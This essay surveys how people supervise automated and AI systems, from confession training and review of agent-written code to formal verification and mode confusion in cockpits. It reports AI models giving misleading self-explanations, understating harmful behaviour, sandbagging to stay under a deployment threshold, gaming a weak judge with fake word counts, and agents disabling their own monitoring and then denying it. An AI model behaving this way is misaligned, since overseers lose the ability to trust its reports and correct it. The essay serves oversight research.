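Mayne and colleagues report more favourable results. They asked 18 models to explain decisions such as whether a patient has heart disease, then had five other models predict how each would decide similar cases. Every model's explanations helped, closing 11 to 37 per cent of the gap to perfect prediction. They also helped more than explanations by other models, even stronger ones, that had given the same answer, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack. *Do LLM Self-Explanations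 Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a similar experiment that includes human users.

But between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next case wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on into four men rather than swerve into four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. A supervisor who had read only the first explanation would have no reason to suspect that gender mattered.

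Questions about a model's general tendencies work less well than questions about a decision it has just made. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that what models said they would do in a described situation barely predicted what they did, and that models understated their harmful behaviour. Asking about a generic subject instead of the model itself gave better predictions. A supervisor who asks an agent "Would you ever delete a failing test?" therefore learns little about that agent.

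Developers publish few measurements that would help a supervisor choose between models. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI report some results but use different measures.

### Training models to confess

A developer can also train a model to report its own failures. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model has answered, a system message asks for a second output, the confession, which has three parts:

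1. a list of the explicit and implicit instructions that the answer should have followed
2. an assessment of whether the answer followed each of them, with reasons
3. a list of uncertainties and difficult judgements

A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness. This score never affects the reward for the main answer, so training does not penalize the model for admitting that it cheated.

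OpenAI tested the method on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the probability that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4 per cent. As worded, this is a share of all runs, including those in which the model broke no instruction. If the model had broken an instruction in a fifth of the runs, for example, it would have failed to confess in 22 per cent of those.

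In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak model to judge both the answers and the confessions. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences regardless of their real length. The answers got worse during training, but the confessions improved, and by the end the model admitted nearly all its failures.

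*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model may cheat on a task and then confess honestly, because each can be the easier way to earn reward. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a programming task and a 50 per cent chance of getting a fake solution past the tests. Faking then earns more reward. A false confession might also fool its judge half of the time, but an honest one only has to show how the fake works, which is easy to do and verify. If the honest confession convinces the judge more than half of the time, it earns more reward than the false one.

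This argument is convincing for admissions but much weaker for clean reports. A judge can verify that a model cheated in one place by looking at that place, but to verify that the model followed every instruction, it has to examine the whole answer, which is the task it was too weak for. A capable model that can predict what its judge will overlook could therefore still benefit from falsely reporting that it followed every instruction.

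Most of the missed confessions in OpenAI's tests came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model had not noticed its mistake. This makes deception less of a worry, but the supervisor also needs to know about mistakes the model hasn't noticed.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer training run. Training made the model more likely to admit that bad behaviour had broken an instruction, except in a test of sandbagging (doing badly on purpose). In that test, the model was told that a model scoring above 50 per cent would not be deployed. The trained model often admitted giving wrong answers but not that it was trying to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues also note that a confession may miss problems that nobody thought to ask about but that a chain of thought might reveal.

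A model can also confess to a trait it doesn't have. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct confessed to four traits that nobody had trained into it, on 17.5 to 20 per cent of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5 per cent. One of the traits was inventing citations, which ordinary language models sometimes do, so a few of these confessions may have been true.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains an adapter, a small set of additional weights, to produce the honest reports, and switches it off while the model writes its main answer. Training the adapter therefore cannot make the main answers worse, whereas confession training changes the same weights that produce the main answers.

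Untrained reports remain a problem in practice. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring and that one had then denied it, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

### Choosing an answer to act on

A checked proof can settle a disagreement between two departments about whether the arbiter missed a deadline, provided both accept the log. A proof is also the only one of these answers that another program can safely act on by itself, for example by shutting down the chip after a double grant.

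A simplified model helps people learn how a system usually behaves and plan around it. The head of department 2 can use the summary to plan a quiet morning, but before a busy one she should ask the engineer to run the controller's table on simultaneous requests.

A language model's report on its own behaviour is best used to decide where to look. If a coding agent confesses that it changed a test to make it pass, a supervisor can open that test to check. If it confesses nothing, she should still make every check she had planned. The list of uncertainties may be the most useful part of a confession, because it can reveal an ambiguous instruction, which she can then rewrite.

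## Supervising code written by language models

Instead of writing the three arbiter formulas, an engineer can ask a coding agent to "write a service that shares the printer fairly between two departments". "Fairly" could mean taking turns, first come, first served, or equal numbers of pages. The agent will pick one of these, perhaps without mentioning it. It also has to decide what happens to waiting jobs after a power cut and whether an administrator can jump the queue. No tool can reliably mark which of these choices the request required, because readers may disagree about what it means.

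The generated code is also far longer than the arbiter's table of twelve cells. *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (Stolze and Strässle, 2026) quotes a software architect who takes three to four times as long to review a generated feature as the agent takes to write it. At that rate, a developer who runs three agents at once has at least an hour and a half of reviewing to do for every ten minutes the agents work, so she has to decide what to read and what to check in some other way.

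### How developers divide their attention

Park and colleagues watched 19 experienced developers for about 40 minutes each as they supervised their usual coding agents on tasks from their own projects. The developers thought aloud as they worked and afterwards drew diagrams of how they supervise. The researchers used these observations and diagrams to derive seven stages to replace Sheridan's five.

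| Stage | What the developer does | Relation to Sheridan's stages |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Sets goals, limits and success criteria | Includes the first instructions, which used to belong to "teach" |
| Monitor | Follows the agent's reasoning, commands and file changes | Much the same |
| Wait | Leaves the agent running and does something else | New |
| Review | Reads the changes, runs tests, tries out the feature | Used to be part of "monitor" |
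| Teach | Prompts the agent again to correct its work | Now only for corrections |
| Manual fix | Corrects the code herself | Used to be part of "intervene" |
| Update assets | Records lessons in files that the agent reads next time | Replaces "learn" |

Two of these changes could leave the developer with a poorer understanding of the system. First, she doesn't see how the agent arrives at its result while she waits, and one participant spent that time watching YouTube. Second, the supervisor in Sheridan's last stage improves her own understanding of the system, but a lesson saved in a file can improve the agent's next attempt without teaching her anything.

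The researchers then looked for the same stages in 102 Reddit threads from the summer of 2026, with 12,912 comments. They found that developers struggle to keep the agent doing what they intend, to maintain the quality of working code, and to keep understanding a codebase they no longer write. Some deal with the last problem by reading the code or questioning the agent while it works. Others write the difficult architectural parts themselves.

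Many developers put most of their effort into the plan. One writes a "change contract" that lists the files the agent may edit, the expected behaviour and what the agent must not change. A rule about which files may be edited is a safety property in plain English, and a short program can check it, unlike a rule that depends on a word such as "fairly". Another developer writes pseudocode for the agent to fill in, and so knows the design before any code exists. Some have a second model criticise the plan until both models agree.

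The study describes what developers do but doesn't test which habits produce better software. The participants saw Sheridan's five stages before they drew their diagrams, which may have made the two schemes more alike.

### Diagnosing a system that nobody has read in full

Stolze and Strässle interviewed five practitioners, whom they chose from 50 respondents to a survey of computer science alumni. They conclude that teams can no longer rely on code review alone and now spread supervision over three layers. For the printer service, the layers might be:

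- Preventive: a file tells the agent that all print jobs must go through the arbiter module.
- Executable: an automatic check stops the build if any other module contacts the printer directly.
- Human: an engineer judges whether the division into modules still makes sense.

One interviewee turns every important rule into an automatic check, because the agent may overlook the file but the check examines the code however it was written. People still have to judge what such rules can't cover, such as whether a design will be easy to maintain in five years.

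Tests miss a problem that Stolze and Strässle call "false correctness". One interviewee described it as code that is "functionally correct, but nobody understands why". An engineering manager could not change parts of a system because he could no longer trace why they were built that way. In one of his projects, generated changes piled up for months without enough review, and the team had to discard a substantial feature and rebuild it.

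A senior engineer at a digital agency proposed operational explainability as a substitute for understanding every line. Engineers must be able to diagnose the system and reconstruct what it did whenever they need to, using logs, diagrams and layers of abstraction. For example, if a job from department 2 got stuck at noon, an engineer should be able to find the request, the rule that held it back and the code that applied the rule, even if she hasn't read the rest of the service.

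This is close to queryability, although an engineer may need an afternoon to work out the answer. It suits faults that somebody notices and can still fix. A service that quietly favours department 1 may never prompt anyone to investigate, and a diagnosis won't restore records that a faulty migration has deleted. The architect quoted earlier similarly says that a short-lived prototype may not need anyone to understand its code line by line, but a database migration requires precise understanding of every statement.

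The evidence for operational explainability is thin. The term comes from one interviewee, who later became a co-author of the paper, although Stolze had already settled the themes of the analysis by then. Nobody has tested whether teams that work this way find faults faster. Generated code also does not always become hard to maintain. Stolze and Strässle cite an experiment with 151 professional developers that found no significant difference in maintainability between code written with and without AI.

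### Steering hundreds of programs

In program evolution, a language model writes hundreds of programs. The user supplies a first program and a function that scores programs. The system picks a program, usually one with a high score, and the model rewrites it. The scoring function then runs the new version, which joins the population of programs for the next round.

Liang, He and colleagues (2026), in *EvoMaestro*, interviewed eight software engineers and research students about an existing interface for such runs. The interface gave them plenty of scores and code, but they struggled to see the idea behind each program. The researchers built EvoMaestro, which shows the population as a tree and groups programs by the model's description of each program's idea instead of by the wording of the code. It flags programs that score at least 15 per cent higher than their parent, and a chat assistant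 explains the code on request. Users can suggest a change in English, merge two programs, prevent one from having descendants, or slow down and pause the run.

A co-author used the system for about 16 hours over seven days to improve a program that routes traffic in a computing cluster. After the system had generated 92 programs, he noticed that the best ones he inspected ran for at most 20 of the 50 seconds they were allowed. He suggested that the best program keep searching until just before the limit, and its score rose from about 44,000 to 44,500. Merging two programs with complementary methods raised the score to 45,000. By the end, the population had more than 200 programs and a best score of 45,800, and the co-author had written no code.

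The supervisor found unused time in the evaluation results, so he could intervene usefully without reading every program. But there was no comparable run without him, so nobody knows how much of the improvement came from his steering.

In a separate study, 12 people used both EvoMaestro and the older interface. With EvoMaestro, they rated their understanding at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.65 for the older interface, and reported a lower mental workload. These ratings show only that people felt better informed, and the study did not compare the quality of the final programs. The chat assistant was the highest-rated feature, though Liang and colleagues warn that its explanations can be plausible but wrong.

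### What developers learn when a model writes the code

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether AI assistance affects the skills that supervisors need. They gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library, new to all of them, for running several operations at once. Half the developers, chosen at random, had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and the concepts behind the library.

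The group with the assistant scored 17 per cent lower, a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation (p = 0.010). They were not significantly faster either, partly because some of them spent a lot of time writing questions to the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched all the screen recordings and identified six ways participants used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score |
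|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code | 19.5 | 39% |
| Relied on it more and more | 22 | 35% |
| Had it debug the code repeatedly | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then worked to understand it | 24 | 86% |

The last group took only four and a half minutes longer than the first and scored more than twice as high. However, participants chose how they worked, and people who ask follow-up questions might have done well anyway. Each average also depends on just a few people, since only 26 were spread over six patterns. The comparison between the two randomly assigned groups is much stronger evidence.

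The experiment measured what people learned about an unfamiliar library in a single session, so it doesn't show that experienced developers lose skills they already have. The assistant only answered in a chat window, whereas current agents edit files and run programs themselves. A developer who lets such an agent work unsupervised may learn even less, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Why results are not enough

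Many teams correct generated code by running it, looking at the tests and measurements, and asking the agent to fix whatever looks wrong. This removes only the errors that show up in those results.

Suppose the engineer asks an agent to reduce the average waiting time for the printer, and the agent also writes the script that measures it. The script averages only over granted requests. If both departments keep making requests at the same moment, an arbiter that serves one immediately and the other a step later has an average wait of half a step. An arbiter that always serves department 1 immediately and never serves department 2 has an average wait of zero, so each round of improvement favours the unfair arbiter. The tests pass because the script runs without errors and calculates its average correctly. An engineer who read the script could notice that it leaves out unanswered requests.

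Some AI safety researchers consider this kind of error especially dangerous in their field. If a bug in the scoring code makes a training method look safe, a laboratory may deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the bug. Researchers also tend to check disappointing results more carefully than welcome ones, so they are more likely to miss errors that make their results look better. This is less of a problem in competition programming because an independent judge runs each solution on tests the programmer hasn't seen, a check that most research code lacks.

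An agent may also produce a flattering result by cheating. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed successful runs on tasks that take more than eight hours and found that at least 16 per cent were illegitimate. This suggests that a team has to understand generated code well enough to confirm that it carries out the intended experiment. Documentation written by the same agent can help a reader navigate the code, but it isn't independent evidence of what the code does.

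This is a convincing argument that good results can hide bad code, but a less convincing one that readers will find the errors, since code that only looks correct can fool reviewers too. Still, reading the code has the advantage of not depending on the measurements. A team without time to read everything could start with the scoring code, because every later result depends on it.

### Why automatic checks might be enough

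Advocates of automatic checks argue that people can't review more code just because coding agents write more. If somebody must read everything, they say, the rule will either slow the work or become a formality, whereas an automatic check is as thorough on the thousandth change of the day as on the first.

OpenAI has a model review every proposed change to its internal code. In Trębacz (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk about this system, the rule is that a comment should save more than it costs. If p is the probability that the comment is correct, the reviewer should make it when

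p × (cost of the bug) > (cost of checking the comment) + (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)

Suppose catching a bug saves ten hours, checking a review comment takes one hour, and a false alarm wastes another hour. A comment that is 30 per cent likely to be right saves three hours on average and takes up 1.7, so it is worth making. At 10 per cent, it saves one hour and takes up 1.9, so it is not worth making. The reviewer works much better with access to the whole codebase than with the change alone.

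More than 80 per cent of developers' reactions to the reviewer's comments were positive. That figure doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed, because developers could react only to the comments it made. Trębacz also reports that developers have begun to treat the model's approval as proof that a change is safe. The same model writes and reviews the code, so it may miss its own mistakes or learn to write code that gets past the review.

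Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. If the model writes an invalid proof, a small, verified proof checker will reject it, and the model must try again. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, likewise sees verification as a response to the gap that coding agents leave in our understanding of programs.

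A proof also partly answers the objection to judging code by its results, because it covers inputs that nobody has measured. Requiring a proof that every request eventually gets a grant would have ruled out the arbiter that ignores department 2, but the engineer would have had to think of that requirement first.

The head of Anthropic's Claude Code recently had a model formalise one of the company's software kits and got 16 proposed changes that fixed bugs and race conditions (errors that depend on the order of events). In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) welcome this as a way to find bugs but make the same point, that it doesn't establish that the code is correct. Their point holds even though they work for a verification company that would benefit from demand for specifications.

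The dispute therefore depends largely on whether people can say in advance what would count as a failure. They can list many of the important ways a program that reads image files could fail, such as writing outside its own memory. Researchers testing whether a model is honest often discover what could go wrong only while they are building the experiment. Automatic checks can replace much of the code reading for the image program, but far less of it for the experiment.

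### What remains to be read after a proof

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports the largest trial of this approach so far. Working with Theorem, a formal methods company, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes (fuzzing).

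A fuzz test is a program that passes an input to a library. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, explains how the project turned these tests into proofs:

1. A program converts the fuzz test into a formal specification, which says that no input of up to 64 megabytes causes a failure.
2. Claude writes a proof of this for the compiled code, in the language of the Rocq proof assistant.
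3. Rocq checks the proof.

Along the way, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Fuzzing could easily miss such a bug, since even a ten-byte input has more than 10²⁴ possible values, all of which the proofs cover.

The proofs come to about 180 million lines. A person reading one line a second, day and night, would need more than five years to read them. The proof checker checks them, so nobody has to. People also don't have to search the library for memory errors that these tests could trigger, which is tedious work that they do badly.

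A supervisor still has to read the statement Claude proved. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where the tests call the libraries. They show that the program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, in a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. She should therefore check whether the tests call the functions her software uses, and whether her processor and compiled code match the model. If Claude repaired the library before proving it safe, she should also read the repair, since a patch can stop a crash by rejecting files that the old version read correctly.

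She also needs other evidence that the library gives the right answers. An arbiter that reads every request, grants nothing and exits normally would pass this kind of proof. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes the general problem. Logic bugs break the unwritten rules about how software should behave, but rarely cause the failures that automatic tools detect.

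A more demanding specification can cover some of these bugs. In the same project, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression library, conforms to RFC 1950, the public standard for its data format. The supervisor then has to compare the formal specification with the standard, and specifications are hard to read, as the experiments with games and traces showed. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but takes little confidence from the phrase "formally verified", which people use for many different things. A developer who hears it should ask what property the proof establishes, and for which program.

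### Code that comes with a justification

A department head can't read a Rocq specification or a script. Xu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose that coding systems give such users a justification along with the code. The justification should have cognitive alignment, meaning that a person without programming knowledge can follow it. It should also have semantic faithfulness, meaning that it accurately reflects how the system reached its decision and that a program can check it against the code.

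Their example is a website that lets users upload a profile picture. For security, it should accept only files whose names end in .png. Xu and colleagues suggest two ways to train a model to justify its code for this:

- Reward the model only if its justification discusses the restriction to .png files.
- Show the model two versions of the code that behave alike, such as one that never checks the file name and one that only logs a warning before saving the file. Reward it for giving both versions consistent justifications.

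The first reward alone could teach a model to mention .png files regardless of what the code does, so Xu and colleagues add a check after the code is written. A tool links each part of the justification to the part of the code it refers to, turns the model's reasoning into formal rules and compares them with what the code does. For example, if the justification is that the upload is safe because the code contains an "if" that tests the file name, but the program saves the file even when the test fails, the tool detects the contradiction.

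The links are the weak point of this plan because tools have to infer them from the model's attention or from the effect of small changes to the input, and these methods don't always find the real reason for an output. The NASA systems described earlier recorded the links as they derived a program from axioms, but a language model doesn't derive code this way. Xu and colleagues present a research proposal without experiments, so they haven't tested whether the check works on large programs or whether users understand the justifications.

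For the printer service, the most useful sentence in a justification might be "I took 'fairly' to mean first come, first served." If the check works, it can confirm that the code serves requests in that order. The department head can then say, without reading any code, whether that is what she meant.

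## How much a supervisor must understand to keep control

A department head who approves "first come, first served" knows one thing about how the printer service will behave. To operate the service, she also needs to know which commands she can give at any moment and what the system may do on its own. Researchers on human-machine interaction have worked out how much of this knowledge is enough to keep control, assuming the supervisor never forgets anything or looks away.

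### The full-control property

Combéfis and Pecheur (2009), in *A Bisimulation-Based Approach to the Analysis of Human-Computer Interaction*, describe both a machine and its user's mental model as state machines. Commands are actions that the user takes. Observations are actions of the machine that she can see or hear, and internal actions are those she can't notice. Her mental model gives her full control if two conditions hold after every sequence of commands and observations that is possible in both the machine and the model:

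1. The commands she believes are available are exactly the ones that are available.
2. She expects every observation that the machine could produce next.

Let C(s) be the commands available in state s and O(s) the observations possible there. Whenever the same sequence of commands and observations takes the machine to state s and the mental model to state u, full control requires C(u) = C(s) and O(s) ⊆ O(u). The second condition lets the mental model include extra observations because expecting a beep that never comes does no harm, but the model must include every observation the machine can produce so that none surprises the supervisor.

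Suppose the printer arbiter gets a control panel with two modes. In Automatic, the arbiter gives grants as before. In Manual, the supervisor gives them herself. If she does nothing in Manual for ten minutes, the panel beeps and returns to Automatic.

| Mode | "Switch" button | "Grant" button | Beep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | goes to Manual | not available | never happens |
| Manual | goes to Automatic | stays in Manual | goes to Automatic |

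If nobody has told the supervisor about the beep, her mental model contains both modes and both buttons but no automatic return. After she presses "switch" once, the panel and her model are both in Manual. The panel could now beep, which she doesn't expect, so the second condition fails.

This gap can cause trouble. Suppose she switches to Manual to deal with an enormous job, then leaves the room for a phone call. While she is away, the panel beeps and returns to Automatic. When she comes back, she presses "switch" to hand the printer back to the arbiter, but this puts the panel in Manual. Both departments then wait for grants that nobody is giving, until the panel beeps and returns to Automatic ten minutes later.

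Once the supervisor learns what the beep means, she has full control. But if the beeper breaks, the return to Automatic becomes an internal action. Some time after she presses "switch", the panel may be in either mode, and "grant" is available in only one. No mental model can satisfy the first condition in both cases, so more training won't help. The panel needs a working beeper or a light that shows the mode.

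A model checker can test for full control by running the machine and the mental model side by side. It searches for a reachable pair of states that breaks either condition.

### Computing the smallest sufficient model

The supervisor rarely has to know every state of the machine. For a machine without internal actions, Combéfis and Pecheur compute the smallest model that gives full control as follows:

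1. Group together all states in which the same commands are available.
2. Check each group. A command must lead from every state in the group to the same other group. An observation must do so too, but only from the states in which it can occur.
3. Split any group that fails the check, and repeat until every group passes. Each group is then one state of the mental model.

With the panel, the arbiter has three states in Automatic (Idle, "1 waits" and "2 waits") and a fourth state, Manual. In the three Automatic states, "switch" is the only command and always leads to Manual, while requests and grants never take the arbiter out of Automatic. The three states therefore stay in one group, and the supervisor can operate the panel without keeping track of who is waiting.

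Combéfis and Pecheur built on earlier work by Michael Heymann and Asaf Degani, whose main example is a vehicle's transmission. The transmission has eight internal states grouped into three levels (low, medium and high). The driver changes level with a lever, and the transmission shifts automatically within each level. Pushing the lever up in the first or second low state moves the transmission to medium, but in the third it moves straight to high. A driver who knows only the three levels can't predict whether pushing the lever up from low will lead to medium or high.

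Heymann and Degani, in *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces*, also test a model with two low states. In this model, the lever incorrectly leads to high after one automatic upshift. In the real transmission, it leads to medium after one upshift and to high only after two. The algorithm finds the correct model in two splits. It first separates the third low state, because the lever leads somewhere else from there. It then separates the second from the first, because only the second has an upshift to the third. The final model has five states, three of them low, so the driver has to count gear changes unless the designer adds a display.

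Heymann and Degani's own, slightly different test requires the user always to know which mode the machine is in and which comes next, even if the same commands are available in both. Combéfis and Pecheur call such a model mode-preserving, and their tool can look for the smallest model with both properties. Heymann and Degani note that there may be several smallest models, which aren't always intuitive. An engineer may therefore have to choose among them or teach a slightly larger model that people find easier to remember.

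The model a user needs can be much smaller than the full model of a realistic machine. Combéfis and Pecheur reduced a 154-state model of an air conditioner to 27 states. It still needs that many partly because the "up" button is unavailable at the maximum temperature, so the user has to know the temperature setting. If the designer lets people press the button there without effect, a much smaller model is enough.

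In *State Event Models for the Formal Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions*, Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and Pecheur (2014) applied the method to parts of a Boeing 777 autopilot model. One part shrank from 7,680 states to 25. They also found a potential mode confusion in the part that handles airspeed. The complete model, with 38 logic tables, was too large for their techniques.

### Knowing only some of the commands

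Maudoux, Pecheur and Combéfis (2017), in *Learning Safe Interactions and Full-Control*, point out that if training aimed for full control, new operators would be useless until they had mastered the whole system, which may be too complex for any one person. They therefore use a weaker property, which they call control. The operator may be unaware of some commands, but those she believes are available must be available, and she must expect every observation that can follow from what she does.

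How much a supervisor must understand depends on which commands she intends to use. A department head who never touches the panel needs to know only that requests and grants will appear on it. If she wants to use "switch", she must also learn about the beep, but she can learn "grant" later. Maudoux and colleagues break a full-control model down into units like these, which an operator can learn one at a time without risking surprises along the way.

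These calculations produce the model a supervisor needs, but her own mental model may differ. According to *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (2013), an operator's knowledge of any complex system of typical size is bound to be incomplete, because the system can behave in too many ways. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) describes a proposal to build mental models from questionnaires and refine them step by step, but notes that it is still hard to get an accurate model from a person.

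### What the supervisor can see and prevent

A perfect mental model doesn't help a supervisor who lacks the right information or controls. Supervisory control theory makes this precise. Its "supervisor" is usually a program that restricts a machine by disabling some of its events, but the theory's central theorem also limits what a person can do with the same information and controls.

Some events are controllable, which means that the supervisor can prevent them. Some are observable, which means that she notices them. An event can be either, both or neither. Let K be the set of event sequences she wants to allow, together with all their beginnings. As *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026) puts the classical theorem, a supervisor that restricts the machine to exactly K exists if and only if K is both controllable and observable:

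- K is controllable if an event that she can't prevent never turns an allowed sequence into a forbidden one.
- K is observable if sequences that look the same to her never call for different decisions. If the same event can come next after two such sequences, K must allow it after both or after neither.

The rule "department 1 never makes more than three requests in a row" is not controllable, because the supervisor can block grants but not requests. The rule "no job starts when the paper has run out" is not observable if the printer has no paper sensor. The supervisor would have to block the next job only if the paper had run out, but she can't tell whether it has. She can add a sensor or, to be safe, stop the printer for a refill after every 400 pages.

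A supervisor may have several safe policies but no single most permissive one. Suppose anyone can swap letterhead into the paper tray unnoticed, and ordinary jobs must not print on letterhead. The supervisor can lock the tray and allow ordinary jobs, or leave it open and block them. Either policy works, but she can't allow both swaps and ordinary jobs, because an ordinary job might then follow an unnoticed swap. *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages* (Cai, Zhang and Wonham, 2013) introduces a stricter condition. Behaviours that meet it can be combined into one that also meets it, so a largest one always exists, but the condition rules out some policies that would have worked.

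Lin and Wonham studied this kind of observability in *On observability of discrete-event systems* (1988). The theorem covers only the supervisor's information, not how much she has to remember or how she works out her decision. It is still useful when somebody proposes better explanations as a remedy, because no explanation of the arbiter can replace a missing paper sensor.

### The good regulator theorem

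People who argue that control requires understanding often cite Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, but the paper proves a much narrower claim than its title.

In this setting, a system is in one of several states, each with a fixed probability. The regulator sees the state s and chooses a response r, possibly at random. Together, s and r determine an outcome z. The best regulator makes the outcomes as predictable as possible by minimizing their entropy.

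*Claim.* The simplest of the best regulators always gives the same response to the same state.

*Proof.* Suppose a best regulator sometimes chooses r and sometimes r′ in state s, and that these lead to different outcomes. Then it could always choose the response whose outcome is already more common overall. That would make the outcomes more predictable, so the regulator wasn't one of the best after all. Both responses must therefore lead to the same outcome, and a simpler regulator can drop one of them. ∎

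A "model" in this theorem is a rule that assigns a response to each state. In *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth objects that such a rule need not contain anything we would normally call a model. The regulator sees the whole state, so it doesn't have to infer anything. Even a regulator that always gives the same response qualifies if that response is best. A guard who presses "stop" whenever a red light comes on would count as a model of the factory. Low entropy is also a strange measure of success, since a room that is always at 40 degrees has zero entropy in its temperature.

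Wentworth proves a version with more content. The regulator first receives incomplete information about the system and must store what it needs before it receives one of many possible tasks. If the tasks are varied enough, the stored information must be sufficient to calculate the probability of each state of the system. This is closer to a supervisor's situation, because she studies a system before she knows what will go wrong. The guard's rule may be enough for a single, known emergency.

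### Mode confusion in cockpits

Pilots have supervised complicated controllers for decades, and some of their accidents resemble the trouble with the printer panel. Bredereke and Lankenau, in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, describe a mode confusion as a situation in which the behaviour a user observes does not match her mental model.

In January 1992 an Airbus A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The crew set the descent with a knob that controlled either an angle or a vertical speed, depending on the mode. Investigators thought it likely that the crew wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees but had the aircraft in the other mode, where the same digits meant 3,300 feet per minute, about four times as fast as intended. The mode-preserving condition matters because the knob works in both modes, so a test that checks only which commands are available could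 miss such a danger.

In July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck a sea wall short of the runway at San Francisco, and three passengers died. The pilot thought the automatic throttle was maintaining the aircraft's speed, but he had selected a mode in which it stopped doing so after he pulled the thrust levers back. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that inadequate descriptions of this system in Boeing's documentation and the airline's training contributed to the crash.

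Both crews' displays showed the mode. The formal definitions assume that a user takes in every observation, and Combéfis and colleagues say that they don't model an operator who gets distracted and misses one. A design can therefore pass the full-control test and still confuse a tired pilot on a busy approach.

### The ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why supervisors are so often in this position. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to operators. Operators end up watching for rare failures, although people find it hard to stay attentive for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. They also have to take over when the automation fails, which is usually when the process is hardest to control. By then they may be out of practice, and they need time to work out the state of the process.

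A better controller can make this worse, because a supervisor who intervenes once a year gets less practice than one who intervenes every day. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* (Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues, 2020) adds that people grow less careful with machines as they get used to them, for example by cutting corners or passing closer to obstacles. Any guarantee based on assumptions about the operator's behaviour may therefore weaken over time, even if the robot stays the same. The paper suggests monitors that detect such changes while the system runs, much as some cars already check where a driver is looking and suggest a break.

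### Whether it helps to show people more

If supervisors lose track of what a system is doing, an obvious remedy is to show them more of it. In 2022, Koen van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed experiments on this in safety-critical fields. Operators who could see more of a system's state and reasoning generally understood the situation better and performed better, without a higher mental workload.

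The results are less encouraging when an AI system gives advice and a person makes the decision. A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23. Whether the AI explained its advice made no significant difference to the second comparison. Most of the experiments were about separate decisions, such as whether a review is fake, so they are weaker evidence about someone who watches one system all day.

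In a 2025 meta-analysis of 90 studies, Zahra Atf and Peter Lewis found a significant but moderate positive correlation between explanations and trust. But more trust helps only if people trust the right answers. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) describes a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

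Some kinds of explanation seem to help more than others. In other studies that Lumbroso cites, displays of how much each feature counted in the AI's recommendation didn't help people decide, but examples they could compare for themselves did. With language models, people relied less on wrong answers when they had a source to check or noticed an inconsistency. People also relied less on bad advice when they had to make their own decision before seeing it, though they liked that design less.

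In the arbiter's case, the department head may therefore gain more from a link to the log entry that delayed her job than from a fluent paragraph about fairness. The evidence also suggests judging a new display by whether people catch more of the system's mistakes, since trust ratings can rise even when people catch no more of them.

### Calling a person in time

A system could also leave the supervisor alone most of the time and call her only when it needs help. Li, Sadigh and colleagues (2014), in *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems*, show how to build such a controller from a specification that no fully automatic controller can satisfy. They set four requirements:

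- The controller decides whether to call from what has happened so far, without relying on predictions.
- It calls as seldom as possible, weighing the risk of failure against the cost of having a person in charge.
- It calls at least T steps before a possible failure, where T is the time a person needs to respond.
- It works correctly until the call and for the next T − 1 steps.

Their method starts from the counterstrategy, the environment's plan for making the system fail:

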